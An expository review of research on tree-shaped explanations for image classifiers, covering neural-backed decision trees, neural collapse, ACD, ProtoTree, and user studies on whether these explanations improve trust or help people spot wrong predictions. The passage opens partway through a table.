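| Logit | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
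| Network's softmax | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Path probability in the tree | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The soft rule predicts dog, but the greedy route goes to vehicle and ends at car or truck. This helps accuracy because the tree recovers from a bad first step, but it is awkward for an explanation because a viewer who follows the likelier branch from the root will expect a vehicle.

The root's output also conflicts with the network's own softmax, which gives the two animals a combined 59 per cent. Averaging causes the gap because cat's low logit pulls down the whole animal branch, even though a photograph that looks nothing like a cat may still show a dog. If cat's logit were −2, the network would still predict dog, with a probability of 0.58, but the tree would give dog only 0.12 and car and truck 0.44 each.

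Another scoring rule would avoid this. If each node's score were the logarithm of the sum of e raised to its classes' logits, the path probabilities would equal the network's probabilities. But this would be true of any tree, even one with its classes shuffled, so the match would not be evidence for the tree's shape. With averages, the shape affects the tree's answers, so we can test the shape.

### The tree before and after retraining

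Wan and colleagues report enough results to compare several readings of the same kind of network, the convolutional ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (200 classes of small photographs).

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Original network read as a tree | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Retrained network read as a tree | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
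| Retrained network with its ordinary last layer | not given | 76.96% | 66.55% |

Replacing the original network's ordinary last layer with the tree lowers accuracy only a little with ten classes, but by 14 percentage points with 100 classes and almost 19 with 200. The tree and the last layer must therefore disagree on at least that share of the test images. The tree fails to describe how the original network classifies images in both of the larger datasets.

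After retraining, the tree is as accurate as the original network, so it describes the retrained network much better than the one it came from. The fit is still imperfect on TinyImageNet, where the retrained network is 2.3 points more accurate with its ordinary last layer than with the tree.

Supporters can reply that the tree can replace the ordinary layer. If a hospital, for example, deploys the tree, the path probabilities are the model's actual calculation and the original network no longer matters. This is a good argument, and the loss of accuracy is small. EfficientNet's accuracy on ImageNet falls from 77.23 to 76.60 per cent when the tree replaces its last layer. The accuracy of WideResNet, which is larger than ResNet18, changes by less than a percentage point on each of the three smaller datasets and improves on CIFAR-100.

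However, the argument does not cover hard inference, the greedy route that follows the likelier branch at each step. On CIFAR-100, the retrained ResNet18 is right 74.29 per cent of the time with hard inference and 77.09 per cent with soft inference. The greedy route therefore leads to a different class from the model's answer for at least 2.8 per cent of images. With WideResNet on TinyImageNet, the gap in accuracy is 3.3 points.

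A user who needs the route and the answer to match can choose hard inference and accept the lower accuracy. The code sample in *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), a plain-language account of the method, loads the hard version. It uses WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where both inference rules score 97.55 per cent.

The tree's uncertain choices may help with checking labels. Wan and colleagues looked for ImageNet photographs on which some of the tree's choices were confident and others were close to even. About half of the examples they display contain two objects that could each justify a label, such as two different animals. The photographs on which the ordinary network was most uncertain were less often ambiguous in this way, though this comparison rests on a small set of displayed images.

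### Whether another tree would do as well

If the tree reflects the network's own structure, it should work better than trees from other sources. Wan and colleagues compared it with WordNet's hierarchy and with two decision trees grown from the network's representations of the training images. One was grown using information gain, a standard measure, and the other using OC1, an older algorithm.

| Tree, with ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
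|---|---|---|---|
| From the network's weights | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| WordNet | 94.37% | 74.08% | 60.26% |
| Information gain | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| OC1 | 94.33% | 38.67% | 15.63% |

The weight-based tree is the most accurate throughout. The last two trees also use different decision rules, so their low scores are weak evidence about the arrangement of the classes. The WordNet tree is a more informative comparison. It trails by only three or four points, and its 74.08 per cent on CIFAR-100 is far above the 61.93 per cent that the network's own tree reached without the tree loss. This suggests that training can fit a network to a tree that did not come from it, so high accuracy after retraining cannot show that the tree was in the original network.

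The comparison lacks a tree with shuffled classes. If a retrained ResNet18 reached 73 per cent on CIFAR-100 with a shuffled tree, the 74 per cent reached with the WordNet tree would look unimpressive. Retraining also improves the ordinary last layer, by between 0.8 and 2.4 points in four tests. The researchers credit better learning of broad concepts, and testing a shuffled tree would help show whether those concepts matter.

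The tree's shape can also change without any change in the network's answers. Adding the same vector v to every class's weights changes every logit by the same amount, x · v, so the network's softmax probabilities stay the same, as do the path probabilities in any fixed tree. But the clustering can change, because it compares the directions of the weight vectors.

Suppose the weight vectors are (1, 0) for cat, (4, 1) for dog and (1, 1) for truck. Dog is 14 degrees from cat and 31 from truck, so cat and dog join first. Adding (3, 0) to all three vectors leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, but dog is then 8 degrees from cat and 6 from truck, so dog and truck join first. Two networks that give identical probabilities for every photograph can therefore produce different trees. Subtracting the average weight vector before clustering would remove the ambiguity, but the published method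 only rescales the vectors.

### What the node names mean

Clustering produces groups without names. To name a node, Wan and colleagues look up the classes below it in WordNet and take the most specific category that includes them all. For dog and cat, this gives "mammal".

The method works poorly when the network groups classes by something other than kind. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that WordNet lacks entries for shared attributes, such as the cylindrical shape of a pencil and a wire, and for shared settings, such as the water where both fish and boats appear. They say that many such groups occur in their trees. For ImageNet, they could find WordNet names for only some of the nodes.

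A name can also be correct but unhelpful. One choice in the CIFAR-10 tree is between "placental" and "vertebrate". Both names fit the classes on their branches, but every placental mammal is a vertebrate, so the names don't identify what separates the two groups.

The researchers test the node names on classes the network never saw in training. If a node separates animals from vehicles, it should send elephants to the animal side. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, showed it photographs of new classes from TinyImageNet, and counted how often each node chose the correct branch. For comparison, they checked whether an ordinary ResNet18 gave an answer from the correct group.

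| Choice | New classes | Ordinary ResNet18 | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The first row is decent evidence that "animal or vehicle" fits the root. In a separate test with WideResNet and new classes from CIFAR-100, the root chose correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The lower rows are harder to interpret because a node has only two options, while the ordinary network can answer with any of ten classes and may label a deer a truck. This probably explains how the ordinary network scored below 50 per cent on a two-way choice. The tree's network also had the extra training, so the table does not separate the effect of the tree from that of retraining.

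If a proposed name scores badly, the researchers advise trying another. Someone who tries enough names will eventually find one that fits the test images by luck, so the final name needs a check on fresh images.

A node's name can mislead even when it usually works. The tree sent 88 per cent of seashore photographs to a group that the researchers describe as vehicles with a blue background, and classified most of them as ships, although they contained no objects. The node evidently responds to water as well as to vehicles, which a viewer who saw only the word "vehicle" would not expect.

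### Everything before the last layer

The seashores also show the limits of a tree that replaces only the last layer. ResNet18's first 17 layers of weights turn the pixels into the representation x, and every node in the tree receives this same x. The tree can show that x scored higher for "vehicle" than for "animal", but it cannot show whether wheels, water or a blue sky produced that score.

The nodes of the published model share one network, and each node's test compares averaged logits. Nobody has specified a question for the test to answer. *Making decision trees accurate again* illustrates the method in a way that is easy to misread, because it shows a small neural network inside each node, deciding questions such as whether a dish contains sausage.

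Other tree models try to explain single nodes. *Vehicle Behavior Prediction by Episodic-Memory Implanted NDT* (2024) contrasts neural-backed decision trees, which explain the path from root to leaf, with ProtoTree, which learns a typical example, or prototype, for each node. A viewer can look at the prototype to see what the node responds to, but the training process is more complex.

### When every class is equally far from every other

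Neural collapse is a more basic threat to trees built from the last layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image datasets, and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In this phase, the representations of each class's training images shrank towards their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The weight vectors aligned with the class means, so they became equally spaced too.

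We can find the angle between C vectors of length 1 that sum to zero and have the same cosine c between every pair. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c, because each vector's dot product is 1 with itself and c with each of the others. The sum is zero, so c = −1/(C − 1). For four classes, every cosine is −1/3 and every pair of vectors is about 1.63 apart, so dog is exactly as far from cat as from truck. Papyan and colleagues point out that in this state no two classes are more prone to confusion than any other two.

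Agglomerative clustering would still return a tree, but its shape would depend on how the program breaks ties or rounds numbers. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem. In a fully collapsed network with four classes, a photograph of a dog gets logits in the proportions 3, −1, −1 and −1. Whether the tree pairs dog with cat or with truck, the node containing dog averages 1 and the other node averages −1. The branch that contains the correct class always has the higher average, so the greedy route reaches the right answer in every possible tree.

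Test photographs do not follow this pattern. If they did, reading ResNet18 as a tree would not have lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 14 points. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 fails to collapse on test images. But the tree comes from the weights, which the network learned from the training images. A network's weight vectors could therefore be almost equally spaced even if, on new photographs, it mostly confused related classes with each other. For such a network, a confusion matrix would be a better source for a class tree than the last layer.

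### What survives the collapse

Real networks approach collapse without reaching it, and the small differences that remain may carry information. For example, Wan and colleagues found that the root of the WideResNet tree for CIFAR-10 separates the six animals from the four vehicles. A random division of ten classes into groups of six and four would have a 1 in 210 chance of doing this, so this network's weights almost certainly still held some real structure.

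A less accurate network, ResNet10, produced a tree that grouped frog, cat and airplane together. The researchers conclude that more accurate networks have more sensible trees, but two networks are little evidence for a general rule.

To test what remains, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained ResNet-18 on the five labels. The representations collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but within each cluster the two original classes formed separate groups and stayed separate after 1,000 epochs. An algorithm given only the number of groups to look for recovered the original classes so well that a linear probe trained on its groups scored over 93 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set.

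This is strong evidence that some information survives collapse, but it only partly supports the use of class trees. The surviving structure is among images with the same label. A tree with one weight vector per label would have five leaves here, and it could not show that one of them contains both airplanes and dogs.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on class trees, the researchers split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, giving 20 in all. By the end of training, two labels from the same original class were still closer together than labels from different classes, though less so than earlier. Relations between labels can therefore survive training. But this is an easy case, because two random halves of the dog photographs differ only in their labels. The relation between dogs and cats might fade further, since their photographs also differ in content.

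The results also depend on the network. Yang and colleagues saw the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and the structure was stronger under some training settings than others.

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, measured the correlation between distances in WordNet and distances among the classes in a ResNet-50's representations as the network trained on ImageNet. In the top layers, the correlation rose quickly over the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 midway through training and then declined. Like AlexNet, the network learned broad groups first. It reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy on three large WordNet groups after 6 epochs, but took 64 epochs to do the same for random groups of the same sizes.

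A tree drawn halfway through training would thus be closer to WordNet than one drawn at the end, even though the finished network classifies better. A more accurate network therefore doesn't always have a more sensible tree, at least within a single training run. The researchers compressed the representations to ten dimensions before measuring the distances, which may affect the exact figures.

Drawing the tree from an earlier layer might reduce the problem, but it would not necessarily bring the tree closer to human categories. Parker and Onal (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers, but usually less in the earlier ones, where the class means are also separated by smaller angles. In the ResNet-50 that Malashin and colleagues studied, the lower layers matched WordNet less well throughout training,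 and probes on them were worse at recognising even the broad groups. By contrast, Alsallakh and colleagues found that probes on AlexNet's early layers separated coarse groups almost as well as the output did.

### The choice of training algorithm

Whether the last layer collapses also depends on how the network is trained. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares standard training algorithms across more than 3,900 training runs, mostly with two small convolutional networks. The algorithms include SGD, which takes plain steps to reduce the loss, and Adam and AdamW, which rescale the step for each weight. All three can apply weight decay, a small pull on every weight towards zero. Adam adds this pull before rescaling the step, while AdamW applies it separately.

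SGD and Adam produced networks close to collapse, but AdamW did not. No run reached exact collapse, and there is no agreed threshold for declaring it, so Zhao and colleagues compare degrees of collapse.

In some AdamW runs, the class means were almost equally spaced, but the weight vectors were not aligned with them. A tree built from the means could then differ from one built from the weights of the same network. With SGD or Adam, the means and weights point in similar directions, so it should matter less which are used to build the tree.

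The training algorithm also affects the ambiguity caused by adding one vector to every class's weights. Zhao and colleagues prove that under SGD with weight decay, the sum of the class weight vectors shrinks to zero, which removes any shared vector. In one comparison on photographs of clothing, their measure of this sum ended at 0.0002 with SGD but grew to 5.33 with AdamW. It is therefore important to subtract the average weight vector before clustering when a network was trained with AdamW.

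When the researchers moved in small steps from AdamW to Adam, keeping the total weight decay fixed, the network came steadily closer to collapse, but its accuracy on held-out images barely changed. Two networks can therefore classify equally well even though one has much less class structure in its last layer from which to build a tree.

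## Two user studies behind the claim that hierarchies raise trust

Accuracy tables don't show whether a tree is useful to the people who read it, even when it matches its model closely, so Wan and colleagues surveyed people about neural-backed decision trees. These trees classify a photograph through a series of choices built from a network's last layer. The survey questions came from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which examined, among other things, how well people detect a model's large mistakes. In an earlier study of a method called agglomerative contextual decomposition, eleven students answered similar questions about hierarchies of words and pixels. Both studies found that people preferred the hierarchy, but the results are less clear on whether it improved their judgement.

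### Finding the wrong prediction

The usual explanation for an image classifier's answer is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affected the answer. Wan and colleagues object that these maps show which parts of an image mattered but not how the network used them to reach its answer. In their example, a ResNet18 labelled one bird photograph "eared grebe" and another "horned grebe". One label was wrong, but the two saliency maps were almost identical, and both highlighted the bird.

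A good argument for trees is that a viewer can check each step separately, which no heat map allows. For a photograph of a cat, the program printed the path animal, chordate, carnivore, cat, with a probability above 99 per cent at each step. If the path had begun with "vehicle", the mistake would have been obvious.

To test this claim, Wan and colleagues showed respondents three photographs and asked them to find the one the model had misclassified. Respondents saw either saliency maps with class probabilities or the path through the tree with the probability of each step. The researchers hid the final answer in both cases, because a respondent who saw the word "cat" beside a picture of a truck could find the error without using the explanation.

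Respondents found the wrong prediction in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and in 87 of 600 with saliency maps. Wan and colleagues describe this as nearly three times better. But if each response was one pick from three photographs, guessing would give about 200 correct answers. The tree's total is 37 above that and the saliency maps' total is 113 below it, so about three quarters of the gap comes from people doing worse than chance with the maps.

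The tree's small advantage over guessing is probably real. If the responses were independent, guessing would give a total between about 177 and 223 in 95 per cent of surveys. The saliency result is stranger, because people with no useful information should score about 200, and a score of 87 means something in the display steered them away from the wrong prediction. Perhaps the network was confident in its mistakes, or its heat maps looked tidier on those photographs. Without an explanation for the low score, saliency maps are a poor baseline for the tree.

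The survey also put the tree at a disadvantage by hiding its last split, between two single classes, where about 37 per cent of its errors occur. If the survey's photographs had the same share of such errors, 222 responses involved an error that respondents could not see, and guessing would get about 74 of those right. The remaining 163 correct answers would then come from the other 378 responses, a success rate of 43 per cent. That is higher than the overall 39.5 per cent, but respondents would still have missed most of the visible errors.

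Hidden last steps matter beyond the survey. If the model mistakes a dog for a cat, the earlier steps in the path (animal, chordate and carnivore) are all true of the dog, and only the last is wrong. A path can reveal a mistake early only if the correct and predicted classes separate near the top of the hierarchy. Image classifiers tend to confuse similar classes, as AlexNet did, so the intermediate steps are least useful for the most common kind of mistake.

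The survey shows that people can use the path to find some errors, which is a necessary part of warranted trust, but not that they need a tree to do so. The words "animal" and "vehicle" reveal part of the hidden answer, and a heat map contains no such words. Wan and colleagues could have shown another group the network's total probability for all animals, without a tree. If that group had also found about 237 of the errors, the category names would explain the result, not the hierarchy.

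### Advice on blurred photographs

Another survey used photographs so blurred that people could barely classify them. Without help, respondents were right in 163 of 600 responses. Wan and colleagues then showed respondents blurred photographs with two pieces of advice: the original network's answer and its confidence, and the tree model's answer with the decisions that led to it and the confidence of each decision.

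The two models disagreed on every example. The tree model was right on 30 per cent, the network was right on another 30 per cent, and both were wrong on the remaining 40 per cent.

| Result | Responses out of 600 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without advice | 163 | 27.2% |
| Correct with both models' advice | 255 | 42.5% |
| Agreed with the tree model | 312 | 52.0% |
| Agreed with the network | 167 | 27.8% |
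| Agreed with neither | 119 | 19.8% |

The last three counts add up to 598, so two responses are unaccounted for.

Respondents who blindly followed either model would have been right 30 per cent of the time, so the actual rate of 42.5 per cent suggests that respondents chose between the answers with some skill. If those who rejected both answers were right as often as unaided respondents, they gave 32 of the correct responses. The other 223 would then have come from the 479 responses that agreed with a model, a success rate of 47 per cent.

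The tree may have contributed to this skill, but the study can't isolate its effect because no group received the same two answers without the tree's path. Two suggested answers nearly reduce an open question to a choice between them, and a faint furry outline may be enough to choose "dog" over "truck". Seeing the network's confidence could also have helped. The 15-point improvement therefore measures the value of all the advice together.

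Wan and colleagues instead emphasise what they count as an improvement in trust. People agreed with the tree model almost twice as often as with the network. But both models were right in only 30 per cent of the examples, so people would have followed them about equally if they had relied on each according to its accuracy.

The figures also put a lower limit on misplaced reliance. If every example received the same number of responses, the tree model was right in 180 of the 600. Respondents agreed with it in 312, so they agreed with it when it was wrong in at least 132. The paper does not break down agreement by whether the tree was right, which it would need to do to support a claim about warranted trust.

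Blurring the photographs was still sensible, because it gave the advice a chance to affect people's answers. But following the tree model every time would have raised accuracy only from 27.2 to 30 per cent. People gained by knowing when to follow it, so a high overall rate of agreement with the model is not a sign of success.

### Choosing an expert to trust

In the most direct survey, Wan and colleagues asked respondents on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, which of two models, described as experts, they would trust. One model explained its answer with a saliency map and the other with a path through the tree. Respondents could also choose neither. The researchers used only photographs on which the models gave the same answer.

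Of the 374 respondents who chose one of the experts, 65.9 per cent preferred the tree. On photographs the models misclassified, the figure rose to 73.5 per cent.

Both experts always gave the same answer, so people could not have preferred one for being more accurate on the photograph shown. The survey therefore compares the two explanations fairly well, but it cannot show that people trusted the better model.

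The higher figure for wrong answers could be a good or bad sign. Some respondents might have preferred the tree because an odd step in the path let them spot the mistake. Others might have found a wrong answer more convincing because it came with several plausible steps. In an early version of the paper, Wan and colleagues warn that a justification attached to a faulty prediction could mislead an expert such as a doctor.

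The percentages leave out the people who chose "neither", whose responses are the most relevant to warranted trust. If people chose "neither" much more often when the answer was wrong, they were withholding trust where they should. A better design would show each respondent only one explanation and ask whether to accept the answer. The researchers could then compare how often people accept right and wrong answers with each type of explanation.

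### A hierarchy inside one sentence

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) to explain individual predictions. ACD also draws a tree, but its tree groups the parts of a single input, such as words in a sentence or patches in a photograph. These local explanations do not show how a model's classes are related.

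The main example is a network that classifies the phrase "not very good" as negative. ACD uses three steps to show how the words combine, which a method that scores words one at a time cannot do.

1. It gives each word a score for its contribution to the prediction.
2. It takes the highest-scoring groups and tries extending each by one neighbouring word. It ranks each extension by how much the score of the longer phrase exceeds that of the shorter one.
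3. It adds the best extensions to the tree and repeats the process until the tree covers the whole sentence.

In an invented example, "good" scores 2, "very" 0.3 and "not" −0.5. "Very good" scores 3, so adding "very" raises the score by 1, much more than its own 0.3. "Not very good" scores −2.5, so adding "not" lowers the score by 5.5. A viewer can see from the tree that "very" strengthens "good" and that "not" then reverses "very good".

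The scores come from contextual decomposition, which splits the output of every layer into a part credited to the chosen words and a part credited to everything else. The two parts always add up to the real output. At a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the method credits the chosen words with whatever the unit would output from their part alone. If their part is 2 and the rest is −3, the total is −1 and the unit outputs 0, but the method credits the words with 2 and everything else with −2. The words therefore receive credit for a signal that the unit did not pass on.

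Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) raise another objection in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. For the tree to show what changes when phrases combine, a phrase's score should reflect that phrase alone, but ACD's scores also depend on the surrounding words. This is partly because of how ACD divides a layer's bias, a constant the layer adds to its output. Suppose a phrase contributes 2 to a unit with a bias of 1. If the other words also contribute 2, ACD gives the phrase half of the bias, so it scores 2.5. If they contribute 6, ACD gives the phrase a quarter of the bias, so it scores 2.25.

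Jin and colleagues instead replace the neighbouring words with many plausible alternatives and average the effect of removing the phrase. This isolates the phrase better, but someone trying to understand one particular sentence may well want scores that depend on that sentence.

ACD's best feature is that it can locate the step where a prediction goes wrong, which a heat map of single words would not show. Singh and colleagues give the example of a film review that their network wrongly judged to be positive. The tree correctly scores "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. The score becomes wrong only when the two phrases are joined, which suggests that the network combines them badly.

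The researchers also tested whether the trees stay similar under adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a network give a wrong answer. On images of handwritten digits, the order in which pixels joined the tree before an attack correlated with the order afterward at 0.59 to 0.76, depending on the attack. When they built the trees from a simpler score, the correlation was 0.13 to 0.26. Singh and colleagues conclude that ACD captures fundamental features of the image. But the attack changed the network's answer, and a grouping that stays much the same cannot explain that change. The scores attached to the groups might explain it, but the correlation does not measure them.

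### Eleven students and four kinds of explanation

Singh and colleagues tested ACD on eleven graduate students at their own institution who had all taken a machine learning class. The students saw explanations from ACD and three other methods. One of these, contextual decomposition (CD), is an especially useful baseline because it uses the same kind of scores without the hierarchy. Wan and colleagues did not include a comparable baseline.

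One task was to identify the more accurate of two models. The researchers made the worse model by randomly shuffling some of the better model's weights. Each question included one example that only the better model got right and one that only the worse model got right, so students had to judge from the explanations instead of counting correct answers. This comes close to a test of warranted trust, because one model really was better.

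In the other task, students ranked the four explanations by how much each made them trust the model. This table compares ACD with CD on both tasks.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the two models | Choosing the better model | Trust ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 85.8% and 79.8% | No significant difference | ACD higher (p < 0.005) |
| Handwritten digits | 97.7% and 79.6% | Similar results | No significant difference |
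| ImageNet photographs | 42.8% and 32.3% | ACD better, but not significantly | ACD higher (p < 0.005) |

On ImageNet, students beat random guessing only with ACD. The p-values for its advantage over the other methods were between 0.07 and 0.15, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Singh and colleagues call them only suggestive. On film reviews, students chose significantly better with ACD than with two of the other methods, but not significantly better than with CD. That result is evidence for CD's scores over other scores, but it provides little evidence about the hierarchy.

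The samples were very small. Each student answered three questions for each method on each dataset, which makes 33 answers per method and dataset. Even if those answers were independent, students would need at least 22 correct to beat guessing at the 5 per cent level, and they were not fully independent because every student saw the same examples. The hierarchy may well have helped on ImageNet, but the study was too small to show that it did.

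On film reviews, adding the hierarchy raised students' trust but did not detectably improve their ability to choose the better model. A larger study might have found an improvement, but as the results stand, the students' trust is not evidence that they understood the models better.

The trust ranking has a more basic limitation. Singh and colleagues used only examples that the more accurate model had classified correctly, and they told the students that the results came from "the good model". Trust was the right response to every question, so the task could not test whether ACD would also have made students trust a bad model. Later studies of tree explanations included wrong predictions.

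Rankings also cannot show whether trust rose at all. A student who distrusted the model under all four explanations would still have to rank one of them first. The researchers could have asked for a separate trust rating for each explanation and repeated the task with the worse models, which they had already built. If ratings fell further for the worse model with ACD than with CD, that would be direct evidence that the hierarchy makes people's trust depend more on the model's quality.

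### Preference without better prediction

A more recent study also found a gap between liking a hierarchical explanation and learning from it. In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides whom a robot should address in a group conversation and what kind of remark it should make. One version decides in stages, such as whether to address one person or everyone and whether to start a topic or respond to one. A flat version chooses the whole behaviour at once. The researchers fitted decision trees to both versions and used the paths through the trees as explanations.

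In an online study with 20 participants, people preferred the explanations from the staged version (p = 0.014) and rated them as more helpful for understanding the robot. But neither kind of explanation made participants better at predicting the robot's behaviour, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar gap with many more people. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices, most with the help of a model. The researchers randomly assigned people to see a model with two or eight inputs, and to see either its formula or only its predictions. Every group saw the same predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour could come only from how the researchers presented the model.

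People who saw the formula with two inputs were best at predicting the model's answers. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-input version without its formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Yet their own estimates were no closer to the model's, though following it more closely would have made them more accurate. A questionnaire alone would have shown their greater trust but not that it had no effect on their decisions.

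People who could see the model's formula also corrected one serious mistake less than people who could not. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

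These results show that a person can predict a model better and still be worse at noticing its mistakes. They do not prove that tree paths distract people, because the study used a formula rather than a tree. Its central control was to keep the predictions the same and change only the presentation. Wan and colleagues had a similar control when they asked people to choose between two experts, since both gave the same answer, but in the survey of blurred photographs the two models always disagreed.

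### Separating the tree from everything around it

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, express the missing comparison as a subtraction:

value of the explanation = average score with it − average score without it

Both groups must see the same input and the same prediction, and the researchers must assign people to the groups at random. The score can reward accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so an explanation gains nothing by raising trust in right and wrong answers alike. The explanation's value is the difference between the two groups' scores, and it can be negative. In the survey of blurred photographs, the control group received no advice, so the difference measures the combined value of two predictions and a tree path.

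Guo and colleagues also recommend first testing people without explanations to see how much they could improve. An explanation computed from the input and the prediction tells an ideal reasoner who has both nothing new, so it can help real people only by making that information easier to use. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, and found that the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already work out. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one.

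Comparing against a control group that sees no explanation is still not enough, because any explanation may change how people approach the task. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heat maps of the important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for heat maps of random words, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words the maps highlighted.

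In the blurred-photograph survey, only the tree model's answer came with a series of steps, which may have made it look better considered. WordNet can supply a similar path for any class, including one predicted by an ordinary network. To test whether the path itself persuades people, researchers could attach one to the network's answer in a randomly chosen half of the trials and to the tree model's answer in the other half. If people mostly followed the answer with the path, the path would be persuading them, whichever model gave the answer.

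## Whether tree explanations help people spot wrong predictions

In the surveys of neural-backed decision trees, people who saw the path through the tree identified the wrong prediction only slightly more often than chance. The design could reasonably explain this weak result, because a node's name gives viewers little to check. ProtoTree instead shows a picture of what each node responds to. The route it displays is also part of the model's own computation, so it can't misrepresent the model the way a separate approximation can. If a faithful tree is enough to help people catch errors, it should do so in experiments with ProtoTree.

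### How ProtoTree reaches an answer

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, designed ProtoTree to separate very similar classes, such as 200 species of birds. A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, with a vector of 256 numbers for each patch. Every node of the tree holds a vector of the same length, called a prototype. The model finds the patch nearest to that prototype and computes

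p(right) = e^(−distance)

This is the share of the photograph's weight that goes to the right-hand branch, meaning "present". The rest goes left, meaning "absent". The share going right is 82 per cent at a distance of 0.2 and 37 per cent at a distance of 1. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the weight that reaches its leaf. Each leaf has a learned set of class probabilities, and the model's answer is the average of these sets, using those weights.

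Training uses only class labels, with no labels for parts such as beaks. Afterwards, the researchers replace each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs, so they can show it as a piece of a real photograph. Accuracy on the bird dataset stays at 82.2 per cent because the prototypes already lie almost exactly on real patches. A viewer can then follow a route through the tree, such as one that classifies a bird as a scarlet tanager because it has a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye.

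The bird tree starts with 511 prototypes, and pruning the leaves that favour no class reduces these to about 202. ProtoPNet, an earlier model that uses prototypes without a tree, has 2,000 and is right 79.2 per cent of the time. The best opaque network in the comparison reaches 87.5 per cent. Five ProtoTrees averaged together reach 87.2 per cent, but the viewer then has five routes to read.

One route through a single tree, passing about eight nodes on average, is a very good summary of the full calculation. The route to the most probable leaf gives the same answer as the weighted average for 99.9 per cent of test photographs, and the greedy route does so for 98.7 per cent.

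Nauta and colleagues argue that a viewer can trace a misclassification to the node that caused it. This is useful to developers. One node in their tree separated gray catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water behind them. A heat map for a single photograph would not reveal that rule as directly.

A viewer can find a faulty node only by noticing that the model has matched two patches that don't really match. The picture doesn't show whether the network matched them by colour, shape, texture or something else. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge similarity differently from the model. They also found that prototypes near the root were sometimes less clear, probably because a single patch there has to divide the whole dataset in two.

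### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoTree and three other methods on people. GradCAM draws a heat map for an already trained network, BagNet produces heat maps of the evidence it adds up for each class, and ProtoPNet shows matching patches without a tree. The 19 studies had 50 participants each, 950 in all, recruited through Mechanical Turk. The main comparison used bird photographs because few people can tell the species apart, and the researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

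In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and rated on a four-point scale how confident they were that the prediction was right or wrong. Five of the ten predictions were wrong. In the distinction task, they had to pick the correct prediction from four.

Pilot participants found the full ProtoTree overwhelming, so for the distinction task Kim and colleagues showed all of the model's decisions except those at the last two nodes, which they left to the participant. The participant judged whether the prototype at each of these nodes was present, and the two answers led to one of four classes.

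| Method | Agreement: accepted right predictions | Agreement: accepted wrong predictions | Distinction: chose correctly when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With ProtoTree, the average participant accepted 3.3 of the five right predictions and 3.1 of the five wrong ones. Overall accuracy was not significantly better than chance. With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to find support for an answer one has already been given.

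Participants may have accepted most answers because they assumed that computer models are usually right, regardless of the explanations. The agreement task cannot rule this out because it had no group that saw predictions without explanations. With the class names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. The results therefore show that the explanations did little to help participants tell right answers from wrong ones, but do not show that the explanations raised trust in wrong answers.

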